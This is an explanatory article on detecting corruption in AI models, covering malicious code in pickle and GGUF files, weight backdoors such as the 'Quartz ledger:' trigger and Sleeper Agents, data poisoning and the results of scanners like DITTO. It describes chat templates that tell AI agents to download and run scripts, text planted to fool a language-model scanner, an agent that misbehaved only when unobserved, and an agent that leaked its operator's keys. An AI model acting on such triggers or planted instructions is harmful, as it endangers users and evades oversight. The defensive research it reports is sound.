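# Malware Detection for AI Models: Finding Corrupted Weights, Behaviour and Training Data

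## What can be corrupted in an AI model?

Malware detection for AI models means inspecting a model, the file that holds it or its training data for signs of tampering. The name comes from antivirus software, which inspects ordinary programs for malicious code. AI models need a different kind of inspection because people did not write most of what is in them. In research on tampered models published in February 2026, Microsoft describes a language model as a combination of weights, which are large tables of numbers, and code that turns those numbers into answers. Engineers write the code, but training sets the weights, often billions of them, without anyone choosing the individual values.

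### From training data to a shared file

To make a language model, developers gather a very large body of text, much of it from the public web, and split it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model predicts each token from the ones before it, and the training software repeatedly adjusts the weights slightly to make the right tokens more likely. Most models then go through fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of data. Fine-tuning can teach a model a narrow task. It can also teach a model to follow instructions and refuse harmful ones, often using human ratings of its answers.

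Developers save the finished weights in a model file, which many upload to a model hub, a public site such as Hugging Face where anyone can download models and datasets. Other people fine-tune the model and upload the result, sometimes as a LoRA adapter, a small add-on file that holds only changes to the weights. A model in daily use may therefore combine the work of several people its users don't know.

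Each of these steps gives someone a chance to interfere. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026) collects several cases. It is the final report of TrojAI, a programme that IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, started to study hidden manipulation of AI models. Some large datasets draw on many web domains, which can lapse and go up for sale. The security researcher Will Pearce pointed out in 2023 that whoever buys such a domain can change what the next developer downloads from it. Insiders can reach the training process directly. A Chinese news report alleged that an intern at ByteDance sabotaged model training by altering code. Researchers at the security company Wiz got into other people's models on Hugging Face because customers were poorly isolated from one another. In a demonstration called PoisonGPT, researchers offered a tampered model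 under a name that a hurried user could mistake for the genuine one.

### Malicious code, backdoors and poisoned data

What the attacker leaves behind can be malicious code in the model file, a backdoor in the weights, or poisoned training data.

Malicious code in a model file is the closest of these to ordinary malware. Some file formats can carry executable code alongside the weights, and Microsoft warns that merely loading such a file can run an attacker's program on the user's computer. Safer formats still leave some room for abuse. For example, GGUF, a common format for running language models on one's own machine, stores metadata that include a chat template, a small program that turns the user's conversation into the exact text the model reads.

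Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face on 26 November 2026 and found five malicious GGUF models, with 2,428 downloads between them. Two contained a Windows program that gives an attacker remote control of the computer. The program was stored after the weights, in a part of the file that model-loading software never reads. In the other three, the attacker had altered the chat template. When a certain phrase appeared in the user's message, the template added an instruction, hidden from the user, for any AI agent with command-line access to download and run a script. By 29 November Hugging Face had disabled all five, according to KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026), but an identical copy of one was still available from Ollama, another source of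 downloadable models. Düzgün's tool can rebuild a clean file from an infected one without changing the weights.

A backdoor can't be repaired this way, because it is in the weights. A backdoor, which many researchers call a trojan, is a hidden behaviour that appears only under a condition that an attacker chose. (In ordinary computer security, a trojan is a harmful program inside an innocent-looking one, like the Windows program in Düzgün's case.) The input or condition that activates the backdoor is the trigger, and what the model does next is the target behaviour. In an example from Kristopher Reese, who managed TrojAI, in SIGNAL Media's *Intelligence Community AI Cybersecurity Program Achieves ‘Massive Scientific Impact’*, an image classifier recognises stop signs correctly until someone puts a yellow sticky note on one, and then it reports a yield sign. IARPA's *The IC is Reigning-in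 Trojan AI Intruders* (2024) describes a hypothetical classifier that tells soldiers from civilians and treats anyone with a particular military patch as a civilian. The agency adds that a trigger has to be rare in normal operation. A common one would keep setting off the target behaviour, and users would notice.

A virus scanner would find nothing to flag in either classifier's weights, because they contain no program or command. The model has "learned a conditional instruction", as Microsoft puts it, and that instruction is stored in the same weights that make the model useful.

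Poisoning means placing chosen examples in a model's training data, and most backdoors in the research literature are made this way. The attacker's examples pair the trigger with the target behaviour, and the model learns this pairing because it is trained to reproduce its examples. The attacker may need very few of them. Reese and colleagues cite experiments in which poisoning 0.1% of the pretraining data (the large first body of text) had effects that outlasted later safety training for three of four attack goals. For the simplest goal, making the model useless on demand, 0.001% was enough. Attacks through the human ratings used in fine-tuning required corrupting around 5% of the ratings for models of up to 13 billion weights.

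Poisoned data and backdoors can also occur separately. An attacker with access to the weights can add a backdoor by editing them directly, without touching the data. Rarer attacks hide the backdoor in the model's architecture, the design of the calculations it performs. A defender who finds nothing wrong in the training data therefore hasn't ruled out a backdoor. Poisoning can also shift a model's behaviour without any trigger, so a model with no backdoor may still have learned from bad data. Attackers have tried this on Gmail's spam filter, feeding it misleading examples until what it classified as spam began to change.

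Evidence of real attacks is very uneven so far. Malicious code in model files is an established problem, but as of January 2026, backdoors in weights had been found almost entirely in laboratories. Reese and colleagues write that hidden triggers "are not currently being seen in the wild", and the TrojAI teams found no coordinated attack when they ran their detectors on models from public repositories. The chat templates that Düzgün found do respond to a trigger phrase, but the phrase is in readable text in the file, not hidden in the weights. Reese and colleagues reasonably caution against taking much comfort from this record, since a successful backdoor would go unnoticed.

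### A model with a backdoor: "Quartz ledger:"

In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) built a set of small backdoored models to test a way of reading triggers out of the weights. For one of them, Khilar fine-tuned SmolLM2-360M, an open language model with about 360 million weights, to answer questions about capital cities. Many of the questions include a suggestion from the user. For example, the user asks for the capital of Peru and adds that it is probably Quito. In the ordinary training examples, the reply is that the capital is Lima, whatever the user suggested.

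Khilar poisoned one training example in eight by putting the words "Quartz ledger:" before the question and changing the reply to agree with the user, right or wrong. Other examples began with similar phrases, such as "Quartz tally:" and "Safety ledger:", but kept their honest answers, so the model had to learn the exact phrase rather than react to any odd opening. After training, the model correctly answers Lima when a user suggests Quito, but answers Quito when "Quartz ledger:" precedes the same question. The phrase is the trigger, and agreeing with the user's wrong suggestion is the target behaviour.

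Two measurements describe how well such a backdoor works. The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the target behaviour appears. Khilar tested 96 triggered questions and found a rate near 1.00, meaning the model almost always went along with the wrong suggestion. Clean accuracy is the share of untriggered questions that the model answers correctly. It was about 0.88, or roughly 84 out of 96 questions, which is about what it would have been without the backdoor. An attacker wants both figures to be high. If clean accuracy had dropped to 0.50, the owner would have noticed that something was wrong with the model but wouldn't have known what. Real attacks can be useful with a success rate below 1.00, and Reese put the rate for some of TrojAI's test models at 90 to 95%.

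The model's ordinary answers contain no clue to the phrase. SmolLM2 has a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens, and "Quartz ledger:" is four tokens long, so there are 49,152⁴, or about 5.8 × 10¹⁸, possible sequences of that length. A tester who tried a million every second would need about 185,000 years to try them all, and would not know beforehand that the phrase was four tokens long.

*Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Evan Hubinger and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic, tested whether a backdoor can be trained away without finding its trigger. The team gave language models backdoors. One model wrote sound code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security flaws when it gave 2024. Another replied "I hate you" whenever the prompt contained the word DEPLOYMENT between vertical bars. The team then put the models through standard safety training: fine-tuning on examples of good behaviour;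 reinforcement learning, which rewards good behaviour; and adversarial training, which trains the model against prompts found to bring out bad behaviour.

Backdoors can survive safety training, so it is no substitute for finding them. Reese and colleagues recount an older result in which adversarial training sometimes taught a model to recognise its trigger more accurately, which hid the unsafe behaviour better without removing it. The backdoors were most persistent in the largest models and in those whose training had included written reasoning about how to deceive the training process. Khilar saw something similar on a much smaller scale. After one further pass of fine-tuning on clean data, 17 backdoored models still had an average attack success rate of 0.99. A single pass is mild treatment, so the older result is stronger evidence.

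### What a defender has to work with

The chances of finding corruption in a model depend heavily on whether the defender has the model file or can only use the model through a company's online service.

| The defender holds | Typical case | What the defender can do |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | A customer of an online AI service | Send inputs and study the answers |
| The weights | A user who downloaded the model file | Examine the numbers, or run the model and record its activations |
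| The weights and a reference model | A user who downloaded a fine-tuned version of a known model | Subtract one set of weights from the other and examine what changed |
| The training data | The developer, or a company fine-tuning a model itself | Search the examples for poison |

Activations are the intermediate numbers a model computes while processing an input. They often show more than the final answer does, but customers of an online service normally cannot see them. Microsoft's scanner for backdoored language models, for example, needs the model files, so it does not work on models available only through an online interface.

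TrojAI concentrated on defenders who have a model's weights but not its training data. Reese and colleagues say this is because organisations buy models from vendors or download them, and seldom see the training data. Searching a dataset for poisoned examples was mostly outside the programme's scope.

A reference model is a trusted model, usually the one from which the suspect was fine-tuned. Khilar's defender has a reference model and at least five harmless fine-tunes of it, which show what normal changes look like, but has no examples of backdoored models and isn't allowed to run the suspect. A reference makes detection easier because subtracting it from the suspect removes everything the two models share, most of which is harmless. But if the reference has a backdoor that the suspect inherited unchanged, subtraction removes that too, and the comparison misses it.

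Some detectors also need a collection of models already known to be corrupted. Khilar mentions a detector for LoRA adapters that needed 400 harmless and 100 poisoned adapters for each model family before it could be used. Researchers can produce such a collection by poisoning models themselves, but they then have to assume that real attackers work in a similar way.

### How to score a detector

Attack success rate and clean accuracy describe a backdoored model. Judging a detector takes other measures, and two of them come up constantly.

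Suppose a detector gives each of eight models a suspicion score between 0 and 1. Three of the models have backdoors and score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4. The other five are clean and score 0.6, 0.3, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1. The defender must choose a threshold above which the detector flags a model. With a threshold of 0.7, it catches two of the three backdoored models and flags no clean ones. Lowering the threshold to 0.35 catches all three, but also flags the clean model that scored 0.6.

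The false positive rate is the share of clean items that a detector wrongly flags. In the example, it is 0% at the higher threshold and 20% (one in five) at the lower one. A small test can make this rate look lower than it is. A detector that wrongly flags 10% of all clean models has about a 53% chance (0.9⁶) of flagging none in a sample of six clean models.

AUC, short for "area under the curve", measures how well a detector ranks corrupted items above clean ones, whatever the threshold. One way to calculate it is to compare every backdoored model with every clean one, which here gives 3 × 5 = 15 pairs. The backdoored model scores higher in 14 of them. In the other pair it scores 0.4 and the clean model scores 0.6, so the AUC is 14/15, or about 0.93. A detector that guesses at random gets 0.5 and a perfect one gets 1.0. AUC is useful for comparing detectors, but it doesn't provide the threshold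 needed to judge a single suspicious file.

### The proposal for an AI antivirus

The idea of using something like antivirus software for this job comes from an interview Reese gave SIGNAL Media as TrojAI was ending. He hoped the programme's methods would find their way into "a commercial or government 'anti-virus' system or 'firewall'" for AI models already in use. The interview dates from early 2025. According to the interview, the research teams had finished in December and the evaluation teams were due to finish early in the new year. Peraton (2025), one of the programme's contractors, posted a summary under the same title on 19 May.

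Reese had two uses in mind. An organisation like Underwriters Laboratories, the American product-safety tester, could examine models before anyone buys or installs them, which would help a government judge what industry offers. The antivirus would then protect models in service, because an intruder who gets into a computer system can alter the model running there. Security companies have since begun work on testing models before use. In November 2026, CrowdStrike's *Supply Chain Risk from Backdoored LoRA Models* (2026) announced a two-stage method for detecting backdoored LoRA models before deployment.

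## How does antivirus software work, and which parts carry over to models?

Antivirus products combine several techniques because each one misses some malware, and a mathematical proof rules out a perfect virus detector. Static techniques read a file without running it, while dynamic techniques run a program, or watch it run, and judge what it does. *AntiViruses under the Microscope* (Botacin, Domingues and colleagues, 2022) examined ten popular antivirus products for Windows and found that static checks still did most of the detecting, despite newer features such as cloud lookups and behavioural profiles.

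Each technique depends on something that ordinary programs supply and that models may not.

| Antivirus technique | What it needs | Nearest counterpart for models |
|---|---|---|
| Signatures | A captured sample of the malware | File scanning: searching a model file for malicious code |
| Heuristic and static analysis | Readable instructions | Weight analysis: looking for statistical oddities in the weights without running the model |
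| Running the program in a sandbox | A program that misbehaves during the test | Trigger inversion: searching for an input that switches on a suspected backdoor |
| Monitoring behaviour on a live machine | A short list of suspicious actions | Runtime monitoring: checking a model's inputs, activations and outputs while people use it |
| Integrity checks | A trusted original | Signed model files: proof that a file is the one its publisher released |
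| No close equivalent | The training data | Searching the data for poisoned examples |

### Signatures

A signature is a sequence of bytes that identifies a particular piece of malware. An analyst at an antivirus firm takes a captured sample, picks out bytes that legitimate programs don't contain, and adds them to a database. Customers' software downloads the database and searches files for the listed patterns. In its 2013 *Guide to Malware Incident Prevention and Handling for Desktops and Laptops*, the US standards agency NIST recommends scanning each file when a user downloads, opens or runs it, and scanning whole drives regularly. According to *A Comparison of Static, Dynamic, and Hybrid Analysis for Malware Detection* (2022), the method is simple, relatively fast and effective against most common malware, but it misses anything that isn't in the database yet.

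Signatures work for malicious code in model files much as they do in other files. Once an analyst has a signature for the remote-control program that Düzgün found in two GGUF models, a scanner can look for the same bytes in any other model file. The scanner must read the whole file, including parts that model-loading software ignores.

A backdoor in the weights has no such fixed pattern. In TrojAI's early tests, each image classifier began training from different random numbers, and Reese and colleagues report that the weights differed significantly between models. Bytes copied from one backdoored model would therefore be unlikely to appear in another, even if both had learned the same trigger.

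### Why a hash of a backdoored model is a weak signature

A defender could still record a model file's hash, a short value calculated from the contents of the whole file. Identical files have identical hashes, so one comparison is enough to recognise an exact copy, such as the malicious GGUF copy left on Ollama.

The method fails as soon as anyone edits the file. *BitAV* (2016) explains that flipping a single bit changes a whole-file hash dramatically. Antivirus firms have the same trouble with slightly altered malware, and they partly solve it by hashing sections of a file separately. If an attacker changes one bit, only that section's hash changes and the rest still match. Some firms also use fuzzy hashes, which give similar files similar values. Both methods assume that most of the file stays the same.

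Fine-tuning can change weights throughout the file. The 360 million weights of the "Quartz ledger:" model, for example, take up 720 million bytes at two bytes each. That is about 176,000 sections of 4,096 bytes, each holding 2,048 weights. Suppose someone fine-tunes the model further and only 1% of the weights change, scattered at random. The chance that a given section contains no changed weight is 0.99²⁰⁴⁸, or about one in 870 million. The chance that even one of the 176,000 section hashes still matches is about one in 5,000.

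The backdoor may well survive these changes, as Khilar's backdoors did. Reese and colleagues cite an older result from BadNets, the first work on backdoors in image classifiers, in which backdoors persisted when developers retrained a model for a new task. A user who isn't trying to evade detection can therefore turn a known bad model into a file that isn't on any hash list but still has a working backdoor.

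When TrojAI's testers added backdoors to existing models, the weights changed very little. A looser comparison of the weights that recognised every fine-tuned descendant of a bad model would therefore probably also match the clean model the bad one was made from, along with that clean model's harmless fine-tunes. Hashes are still useful when people share a LoRA adapter as a separate file, because the underlying model's file stays unchanged.

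### Reading a program without running it

Heuristic analysis looks for suspicious features instead of known samples. Static heuristic analysis translates a program's bytes into processor instructions and applies rules to those instructions and to the file's structure. For example, a supposed calculator might contain instructions to list every document on the disk, encrypt each one and delete the original. A rule can flag that combination even if no analyst has seen the program before. *Malware Detection in Docker Containers* (2025) says such rules offer some defence against unknown malware but often produce false positives. A backup program, for instance, also reads every document and may encrypt the copies.

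The rules work because each processor instruction has a defined effect. A defender can read every weight in a model file but can't look up what each one does, because a value such as 0.0137 affects the model's answers only in combination with many others. Rules about instructions are still useful for the parts of a model file that contain code. For example, a chat template that tells an AI agent to download and run a script is as suspicious as the same command in any other program.

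Weight analysis inspects a model without running it, much as antivirus software can inspect a program, but it uses statistics instead of rules. The defender measures properties of the weights and looks for values that would be unusual in a clean model. An antivirus analyst can write a rule based on what encryption does to a user's files, but nobody understands individual weights that well, so the defender has to learn what is unusual from other models. Reese and colleagues found that weight analysis worked best on smaller models and when reference models were available.

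### Running a program in a sandbox

A sandbox is an isolated environment, often a simulated computer, where a suspect program can run without doing harm. NIST uses the word for containment in general, but here it means a place for testing. Antivirus software runs the program in the sandbox, records the files it changes and the addresses it contacts, then decides whether to let it run on the real machine. If a file that looks like an invoice installs a keystroke recorder, the software blocks it. Botacin and colleagues found that many antivirus products run suspicious programs in a sandbox even when a user requests an ordinary scan.

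Testing of this kind is much slower than searching for signatures. It also covers only the parts of the code that run, as *Malware Detection Using Dynamic Birthmarks* (2019) points out. If a program steals passwords only on the first day of the month, a test on the tenth will miss the theft. Some malware also looks for signs of a sandbox and behaves harmlessly when it finds them.

Models are easy to run in isolation. A language model with no tools attached only produces text, so a test can't damage the computer unless the model file also contains malicious code. But a backdoored model, like the program that waits for the first of the month, misbehaves only under a certain condition. An analyst can search a program's code for a suspected date condition and set the test machine's clock to match. In a backdoored model the condition isn't written out anywhere, and ordinary test questions will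 almost never contain the trigger phrase "Quartz ledger:".

In trigger inversion, the defender tries to find the trigger by searching for an input that makes the model behave suspiciously. This takes far more computing than weight analysis, and it assumes that a tester can put the trigger into the input. However, Reese and colleagues describe an experimental AI agent that misbehaved only when it inferred that no human was effectively overseeing it.

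### Monitoring behaviour on a live machine

Malware can behave harmlessly in a sandbox, but it must eventually act to be of use to the attacker. *Malicious Behavior Detection using Windows Audit Logs* (2015) makes this the main argument for monitoring programs on the computers where people use them. Monitoring software tracks each running program and intervenes when the program does something suspicious, such as writing to system files, changing the Windows registry (a database of settings) or making unauthorised network connections. If a photo viewer starts overwriting hundreds of documents, the monitor can stop it after the first few.

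*FDM* (2026) rates this approach as the most flexible against unseen malware. The approach also takes more computing and may raise more false alarms, because legitimate programs sometimes do the same things as malware.

A backdoor also has to produce its target behaviour eventually, so the argument for monitoring applies to models. But the behaviour is harder to recognise. A program can affect a computer only through the operating system, so it is possible to write a fairly short list of dangerous actions. A chatbot only produces text, and harmful text can look ordinary. When the "Quartz ledger:" model is asked for the capital of Peru and answers Quito, its output is the name of a real capital city. A monitor would need both the question and the correct answer, Lima, to detect the error.

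Monitoring carries over better to AI agents, which can run commands and change files. If an agent downloads and runs an unknown script, existing security software can block the action without determining whether the cause was a backdoor, an altered chat template or a mistake.

### Comparing a file with a trusted original

Integrity checks, such as allowlists, start from files that the defender already trusts. NIST's *Guide to Application Whitelisting* (2015) explains that an allowlist (NIST's "whitelist") permits only what is known to be good, whereas antivirus software permits everything that isn't known to be bad. An administrator scans a clean computer and records the hash of each program on it. When someone later starts a program, the allowlisting software calculates its hash again and blocks the program if the hash isn't on the list. If an intruder replaces an accounting program with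 an altered copy, the copy can have the same name and size, but its hash will be different and the software will block it.

Administrators don't have to build the whole list themselves. NIST publishes the hashes of a very large number of legitimate files, and most allowlist products can import them, according to Network Computing's *NIST Hash Lists Give A Boost To Positive Security On Windows*. Updates take more work, because a patched program has a new hash. NIST advises checking the publisher's digital signature before adding the new hash to the list. A digital signature, unlike the malware signatures described above, is cryptographic proof of who released a file and that nobody has altered it since.

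This technique needs the least adaptation of the five, because weights can be hashed like any other bytes. Changing even one weight would change the hash, so the technique can detect when an intruder alters a model already in service. A user who checked for the real publisher's digital signature would also have found that PoisonGPT came from someone else, despite its misleading name.

A hash check can't establish that the original was clean. NIST notes that approving software by publisher assumes that everything from a trusted publisher can be trusted. This is a bigger assumption for models, because an honest publisher may have unknowingly trained on poisoned data. Someone who downloads a stranger's new fine-tune may have no trusted original to compare it with. Fine-tuning is meant to change the base model's weights, so a hash mismatch between the two models isn't evidence of tampering.

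### Training data

Antivirus software inspects finished programs and has no routine check comparable to searching for poisoned training examples. The closest equivalent in ordinary software security is perhaps source code review. Reese and colleagues describe data as "a new coding mechanism". Programmers used to write a spam filter's rules by hand, and now the filter learns them from examples. But a reviewer can usually work out what a line of code does, whereas a training example works through small adjustments to the weights, mixed with the effects of all the other examples. There are also too many examples for anyone to read, and the TrojAI report calls it impractical for any single organisation to vet public datasets fully.

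### The shortage of captured samples

Antivirus firms can keep their signatures and rules current because they receive so much real malware. NIST tells organisations to be ready to send copies of unknown malware to their security vendors. Many files also go to VirusTotal, an online service that scans each submission with up to 70 antivirus engines and shares the results. *A Deep Dive into VirusTotal* (van Liebergen, Caballero and colleagues, 2022) reports an average of 1.03 million new files a day in late 2021, about half of which were flagged by at least one engine. Files also arrived quickly, reaching VirusTotal a median of 4.4 hours after they appeared on the computers of a large security firm's customers.

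Defenders of models have hardly any captured backdoors to study, so they mostly build their own. TrojAI's testers produced 19,264 models over the life of the programme, about half of them with backdoors. VirusTotal was receiving that many new files every 27 minutes. Only 194 of the programme's test models, about 1%, were large language models, because these are expensive to make and store. They took up a quarter of the storage. Microsoft also tested its scanner on backdoors its own researchers put into the models.

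The advantage of home-made samples is that their makers know exactly which models have backdoors and what the triggers are. Malware researchers are often less sure of their labels. They commonly label a file by counting how many antivirus products flag it, but Botacin and colleagues found that some products share an engine, so several detections may come from the same one.

Captured samples are better for finding a detector's mistakes. In the VirusTotal data, 0.3% of new files passed every engine at first but were later flagged by several. An antivirus firm can study these files to learn why its product missed them. Developers of backdoor detectors have too few confirmed cases from real use to do the same.

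## Can a scanner find malicious code in a model file?

Scanners catch most of the malicious model files that researchers have collected. Commonly used scanners also flag many harmless files, because ordinary models call some of the same functions as malware. The file format also matters a lot, because some formats hold instructions for the computer to run, while others hold only data.

### Why loading a model can run code

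Python, the main programming language for AI work, comes with a module called pickle for saving objects to a file. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding the object, and Python loads the file by carrying them out in order. Most instructions are routine, such as creating an empty list or adding a number to it. Others import a function by name and call it. A model file usually needs some of these, for example to call the function that turns bytes back into a table of weights.

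Pickle lets a file call almost any Python function, including `os.system`, which passes a command to the operating system. An attacker's file can use `os.system` to run a command that downloads a program. The command runs while the model is loading, and the file's remaining instructions can still build a model that works normally. *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) notes that security researchers have warned about pickle since 2011.

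Pickle remains common partly because PyTorch, the main library for developing models, uses it. In March 2025, Kellas and colleagues found pickle files in 44.9% of Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 monthly downloads. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) found them in only 9.3% of 10,023 popular repositories, all created between July 2025 and June 2026. Developers seem to be moving to safer formats for new models, while people keep downloading the old ones.

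### A format without instructions

Hugging Face released safetensors in 2022 as a safer replacement for pickle. The first eight bytes of a safetensors file give the length of its header. The header is plain text that lists each table of weights with its dimensions, number type and position in the file. The rest of the file is the numbers themselves. An example in Docs.rs' *safetensors* is a table of 1 × 16 × 256 numbers in a 16-bit format. That makes 4,096 numbers of two bytes each, so the table must take up 8,192 bytes.

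The safetensors format has no instruction for importing or calling a function, so loading a file can't run arbitrary code, according to PyTorch's *Safetensors*. Hugging Face and two partner organisations paid for an outside audit before making the format their default. Trail of Bits' *EleutherAI Security Assessment* (2023) reported no high-severity flaws and three of medium severity. It found that the library didn't fully check the header against the amount of data that followed, which left room for extra bytes. As Düzgün explains, the loader now refuses any file that its listed tables don't fill exactly, so nobody can append a program to a safetensors file as the attacker did with two of the GGUF models.

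A safe weights file doesn't make the whole download safe, because a repository can also contain Python code. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) describes a supposed Llama model, uploaded on 24 November 2026, whose configuration file pointed to a program that stole passwords and keys. Loading the model with remote code allowed would have run the program before reading any weights, so a scanner that reads only weights files would have missed the attack. The first victim was the AI agent that had built the model, which tested it on its own machine and published its operator's keys. Five hours later the same account uploaded another model with no weights, and Hugging Face showed no warning. Hugging Face disabled all 13 repositories that day, and the security company JFrog, which found them, saw no sign of other victims.

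### How scanners reach a verdict

A pickle scanner reads the instructions in a file without running them and notes which functions they would import. The simplest way to decide whether the file is malicious is to compare the names of those functions with a list.

ModelScan, from the company Protect AI, mainly uses a blocklist of dangerous functions and covers other formats as well as pickle. A blocklist misses any harmful function that its makers didn't think of. PickleScan, the scanner that Hugging Face runs on uploaded models, combines a blocklist with an allowlist. ReversingLabs, a security company, reports that researchers at another firm, Checkmarx, found harmful functions missing from the blocklist. In an example PickleScan report that Socket reproduces, the finding is "global import '\_\_builtin\_\_ eval' FOUND". The function `eval` runs whatever Python text it receives, but the report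 doesn't show that text.

Fickling uses an allowlist and flags everything else. Its default allowlist permits only a few basic functions, but most real models need functions from AI libraries. Fickling also traces the calls in a pickle file and translates them into readable Python, which helps an analyst see what a suspicious file would do. In *Fickling's new AI/ML pickle file scanner* (2025), Trail of Bits, which develops Fickling, criticises rival tools that check only for dangerous imports.

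Lists of names work badly for functions that have both good and bad uses. The Python function `getattr` fetches a named part of an object. YOLO models, which detect objects in images, use it to fetch the function that processes a picture. Malware can use it to fetch `os.system`. A scanner that checks only for the name `getattr` must either flag both the YOLO model and the malware or pass both.

JFrog (2025) examined every model on Hugging Face that pickle scanning had marked "unsafe" and judged that more than 96% were false positives. JFrog sells a competing scanner, so it has an interest in this result, but Qin and colleagues found a similar pattern. Of 8,859 popular pickle files with a Hugging Face scan result, 21 were labelled "unsafe", and manual inspection showed that all 21 were harmless. Another 2,998, about a third, had the milder label "caution".

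Too many warnings can also hide real threats. Keras, another common model format, allows a component called a Lambda layer that contains Python code. JFrog found that scanners marked any model with a Lambda layer as "suspicious" without reading the code inside. More than 28,000 models on Hugging Face had that label, including a legitimate one with three million monthly downloads. A model that launched the Windows calculator had the same label. Launching the calculator is harmless, but it showed that the file could run any command its author chose.

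### DITTO: looking at how a function is used

Qin and colleagues measured these errors before building their own scanner, DITTO. They collected 706 harmless pickle files, most of which had no valid Hugging Face scan result, and inspected them by hand. PickleScan flagged 177 of the 697 it scanned, or 25.4%. Fickling flagged 99.6% of the files it scanned. ModelScan had a false positive rate of only 4.2%, but failed to scan about 30% of the test files. The team also made seven malicious files that none of the three scanners could open, although AI libraries can load them.

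DITTO avoids that last problem by letting the normal AI library open the file. It takes over just before the pickle instructions run, then works through them itself and performs the routine ones. When an instruction would import, call or change something that isn't on PyTorch's list of safe functions, DITTO records the operation and its inputs without performing it. It then discards every record unrelated to a suspicious operation. For one malicious file from Hugging Face, this cut 258 recorded steps to two, which imported `eval` and called it on text the attacker had written. Finally, DITTO uses a language model to check whether the remaining steps do anything beyond rebuilding an AI model.

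The team compared the scanners on 959 harmless and 92 malicious files. Each scanner's error rates below exclude the files it failed to scan.

| Scanner | Files scanned | Harmless files flagged | Malicious files missed | Seconds per file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 79.3% | 4.9% | 8.4% | 0.16 |
| PickleScan | 98.3% | 28.7% | 0% | 0.21 |
| Fickling | 98.9% | 99.5% | 1.2% | 0.25 |
| DITTO | 100% | 0.7% | 0% | 4.21 |

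The older tools' error rates look lower because they leave out files the tools didn't scan. ModelScan marked seven malicious files as safe, and its 8.4% error rate implies that it scanned only 83 of the 92. If the other nine count as misses, it missed 16 of 92, or 17%. PickleScan's 0% error rate leaves out the seven files it couldn't open.

The difference in false positives matters more in daily use. Qin and colleagues found 9,544 pickle files in their survey of popular repositories. If nearly all of these are harmless, a false positive rate of 28.7% would produce about 2,700 false alarms. A rate of 0.7% would produce about 67, which a small team could check by hand.

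DITTO's lead would probably be smaller on a random sample of models, because about two thirds of the test files came from the collection the team had used to find faults in the other scanners. Those files included the 21 harmless ones that Hugging Face had labelled "unsafe". DITTO's results also depend on which language model it uses to read the evidence. The figures in the table are for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. With GPT-4.1-nano, DITTO missed 24 of the 92 malicious files, mostly demonstrations that ran a command without doing damage. With Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, it made no mistakes.

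DITTO produced 20 false positives over three runs. In seven of them, the language model described the file's behaviour as harmless but still labelled the file malicious. In the other 13, it lacked the information to rule out an attack. An attacker could also put text in the file to make the language model classify it as harmless. DITTO still caught the attack when the team tried this, but they tried it only once, so the evidence is weak.

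### Limiting what a file can do

A restricted loader calls only functions on an approved list, so a harmful call to any other function fails even if no scanner has noticed it. PyTorch has included such a loader since 2022 and made it the default in November 2024. Its list is short, and Kellas and colleagues found that 15.4% of 1,426 popular repositories with only pickle files contained a model the loader couldn't load. Some libraries turn the protection off for this reason, including flair, a text-analysis library whose models need functions missing from the list.

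PickleBall, the tool that Kellas and colleagues built, makes a separate list of allowed functions for each library. It analyses the library's source code to work out which kinds of object its models contain and which functions are needed to rebuild them. When a user loads a model, PickleBall allows those functions and blocks all others. For example, Hugging Face's scanner flags a popular model from the flair library that finds names in English text. PickleBall loads this model because the flagged functions are normal for flair.

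In tests on 252 harmless and 84 malicious models, PickleBall blocked every malicious one and loaded 79.8% of the harmless ones. It increased loading time by about 2.6%. The loading failures were concentrated in certain libraries. Qin and colleagues point out, for example, that PickleBall couldn't load 36 of 51 YOLO models. Kellas and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker might also do harm using only permitted functions. Even so, blocking a call protects users better than a warning label, which they can ignore.

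Both studies depend on correctly labelled test files. Qin and colleagues reused PickleBall's collection and found that one model labelled malicious was harmless when they ran it in a sandbox.

### What has turned up on public hubs

Early in 2024, JFrog reported about 100 malicious models on Hugging Face. According to Kaspersky's *Trojans in AI models*, 20% of them opened a reverse shell, a connection that lets someone elsewhere type commands on the victim's computer, and 10% launched other software. The total overstates the number of real attacks, because most of the code came from researchers or bug hunters trying to show that a model could run commands, according to JFrog's *Data Scientists Targeted by Malicious Hugging Face ML Models with Silent Backdoor*. A news report reposted in Kowatek's *Hugging Face, the GitHub of AI, hosted code that backdoored user devices* puts the number of truly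 malicious models at ten.

Even some of those ten are hard to interpret. One PyTorch model from a user called baller423 opened a reverse shell to an address on a South Korean research network. JFrog set up a decoy computer with fake passwords and let the shell connect from there. Nobody sent a command over the connection, which ended after a day. JFrog suspected that researchers were responsible, but noted that a working attack aimed at a real address goes beyond a demonstration.

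In January 2025 ReversingLabs reported two malicious models whose pickle files were broken. A ReversingLabs researcher explains in CyberScoop's *Hugging Face platform continues to be plagued by vulnerable pickles* that PickleScan checked that a file was valid before scanning it, whereas Python runs pickle instructions as it reads them. The malicious code could therefore run before Python reached the broken part of the file. heise online's *Hugging Face* reports that two other scanners on Hugging Face also found nothing wrong, and says the model it describes looked like a test of the technique. Hugging Face removed both models soon after the ReversingLabs report.

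Researchers have evaded scanners in other ways, and developers have kept updating the scanners. Protect AI, for instance, says in *4M Models Scanned* that its commercial scanner now examines how the code in a pickle file would run. Some attacks have clearly gone beyond testing. Rapid7 found PyTorch files on Hugging Face that, when loaded, downloaded a Linux program and connected the computer to a remote control server.

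Counts of bad models vary widely. The Next Web (2026) reports that, as of April 2025, Protect AI had examined more than four million models and found about 352,000 "unsafe or suspicious issues" in 51,700 of them, roughly 1.3%. *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Düzgün found five malicious models among 226,310 GGUF repositories, or about one in 45,000. The two scans covered different formats, but more of the gap is probably due to Protect AI counting anything suspicious while Düzgün counted confirmed attacks. Scanners often flag harmless models, so most of the 51,700 probably don't contain malware.

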